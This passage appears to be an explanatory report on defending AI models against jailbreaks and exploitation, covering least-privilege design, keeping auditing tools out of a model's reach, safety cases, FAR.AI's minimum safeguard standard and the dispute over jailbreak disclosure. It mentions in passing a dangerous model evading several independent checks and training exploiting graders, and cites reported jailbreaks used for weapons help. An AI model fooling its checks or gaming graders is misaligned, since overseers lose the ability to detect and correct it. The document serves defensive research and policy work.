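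### Designing systems that tolerate failure

In a 2023 research agenda, Gleave and FAR.AI proposed that developers should expect AI systems to be exploitable and limit the damage when someone exploits them. The agenda gave a subjective probability of 20% that researchers would solve the problem of adversarial attacks before transformative AI (AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution), 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would.

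To count the problem as solved, the agenda required only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Attackers could still trick a system into giving them 10% more resources in every trade, or even temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as they did no permanent damage and eventually ran out of exploits.

Gleave doubted that a solution would come early, mainly because nearly a decade of research had made only limited progress. A later solution seemed more likely because companies would have far more money at stake and AI could help with the research. Cryptography offered an encouraging precedent. Codebreakers defeated ciphers for centuries and broke the 1975 Data Encryption Standard in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, remains secure in practice. However, advances in AI may help attackers as much as defenders, and cults can manipulate people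 despite their intelligence.

The forecasts were personal judgements from March 2023, and it is not yet clear whether they were right. The best-defended chatbots now take much more effort to jailbreak. This counts as progress under the agenda's definition, which concerns practical exploitation, even though much of the improvement comes from filters and monitoring around the model. But the improvement covers only some dangers and some companies, and it does little to protect the graders that training can exploit.

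The agenda uses the principle of least privilege from computer security, which means giving each program only the powers it needs, to make systems tolerate failures. For example, an assistant that can draft emails but not send them cannot leak a document by email, even if it follows hidden instructions to do so. Developers then have to secure only a small trusted core, such as the program that controls sending, instead of the whole model.

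The agenda applies the same idea to the helper systems that check an AI during development. The AI should not be able to query an auditing tool, and developers should not use the tool's results for training. Developers should also use several very different checks, such as adversarial testing and inspection of the model's internals, so that a dangerous system would have to fool all of them to avoid detection.

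Isolation has limits. A grader has to send its scores to the training process, so developers can't isolate it completely. Restricting an agent's powers also makes it less useful. And isolation works better for actions than for information, because a company can cancel a payment or restore a deleted file but can't take back instructions for making a weapon.

### Making attacks too expensive

Another approach is to accept that some attacks will succeed, but make them require more resources than most people have. Companies that release powerful models already accept some risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may deploy a model with what it calls High capability once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", even if they aren't eliminated.

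Whether it is enough to make most attackers give up depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a thousand people want to misuse a model, and its safeguards make 99% of them give up. That prevents almost all the harm if they are fraudsters, but if they want to start a pandemic, the remaining ten may be too many. The wealthiest and most patient attackers are also the least likely to give up.

Some of these attackers already exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. An organisation may be able to run a search that takes more resources than one person has, and it can run the search once and share the result with all its members.

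### Making a safety case

A developer can argue explicitly that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than rely on a single test or price. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future regulations.

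A simplified example with made-up numbers shows what such an argument could look like. A company expects 1,000 people a year to seek help with a certain kind of attack. It estimates that 1% will find a jailbreak, half of those will escape detection, and a tenth of those will get an answer that helps them. That gives 0.5 successful cases a year. But if one person publishes a working jailbreak, all 1,000 may be able to use it, and the estimate rises to 50. Writing out the argument shows that safety depends on how quickly the company can find and block a shared jailbreak, which a low success rate in testing doesn't measure.

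The evidence for each step has to match the attackers that step covers. A claim that safeguards hold against skilled attackers needs adaptive tests by people who know how the safeguards work, have at least as much access as real attackers, and try seriously to break them. The tests also have to use the version the company will release. For failures like those described by Srivastava and by Goldwasser and colleagues, even the best query-based tests are not enough. The company would also need evidence about the model's training and internals, and a plan for monitoring it in use.

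OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It admits that OpenAI can't yet produce full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

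A well-organised argument can still be wrong, especially when its author wants to release the product. Outside reviewers with enough access can reduce this problem. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such reviewers can examine evidence that is unavailable to outsiders who can only query the model.

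### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard in July 2026. It lists attacks that a leading model should withstand, limited to those that other developers' existing defences already stop. The first version covers popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways of combining them. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

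FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum, which fits the limits of what a failed search can prove. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that its competitors can stop. Passing shows that a model withstood a known set of attacks, but a new or adaptive attack may still break it. Passing will also become weaker evidence if developers train their models on the listed attacks. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks private, which makes this harder.

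FAR.AI also says that all the weaknesses it found are fixable, and that security is now "a choice, not a limit of technology". It is referring to attacks for which defences already exist, so this is compatible with Gleave's claim that AI systems are exploitable by default. A company could fix all of these weaknesses and still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has discovered yet. The standard would be most useful for the weakest models, which attackers are most likely to choose.

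### The dispute over disclosure

Developers need to learn about a jailbreak to fix it, and the public can't judge a model's safeguards without knowing about successful attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current system often keeps this information from both. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report one that concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into a reward programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without the company's permission, even after it has fixed them.

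This secrecy makes failed searches look more reassuring than they are. Suppose 100 teams attack a model and 20 succeed, but non-disclosure agreements keep the successes secret. Someone who saw only the 80 failures would conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 4% of such teams could succeed, but 20% did. Companies also decide for themselves how severe each jailbreak is, often by unpublished criteria, and they have an incentive to understate the severity.

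Some secrecy is justified because criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but want the restrictions to end after a fix or a limited period. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers private. They could also warn governments and other companies whose models have the same weakness.

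Google disagrees that disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks. It says fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They also tried Google's tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no guarantee of a response. Both sides may be partly right, since a company can often block a particular jailbreak quickly without removing the underlying weakness.

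In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, because a written record could help prove negligence. Anthropic has opened a less restrictive programme for reporting Claude Fable 5 jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, and can publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

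Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask every developer to offer year-round reporting, publish its grading criteria, limit its non-disclosure agreements, and share jailbreak data with other companies. They propose later moving much of this work to an independent clearinghouse, which would grade reports consistently, notify every affected company at once, and publish statistics on how many jailbreaks researchers find and how long companies take to fix them. The clearinghouse would also hold a valuable collection of working attacks, so it would need strong security.

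Their proposal follows a model from cybersecurity, where researchers usually give a company a few months to fix a flaw before they publish it. This works less well for models with open weights, which developers can't patch after release. For hosted models, the CERT Coordination Center already has the right experience, having handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends the Center reports about AI systems. AI companies can still choose whether to take part.
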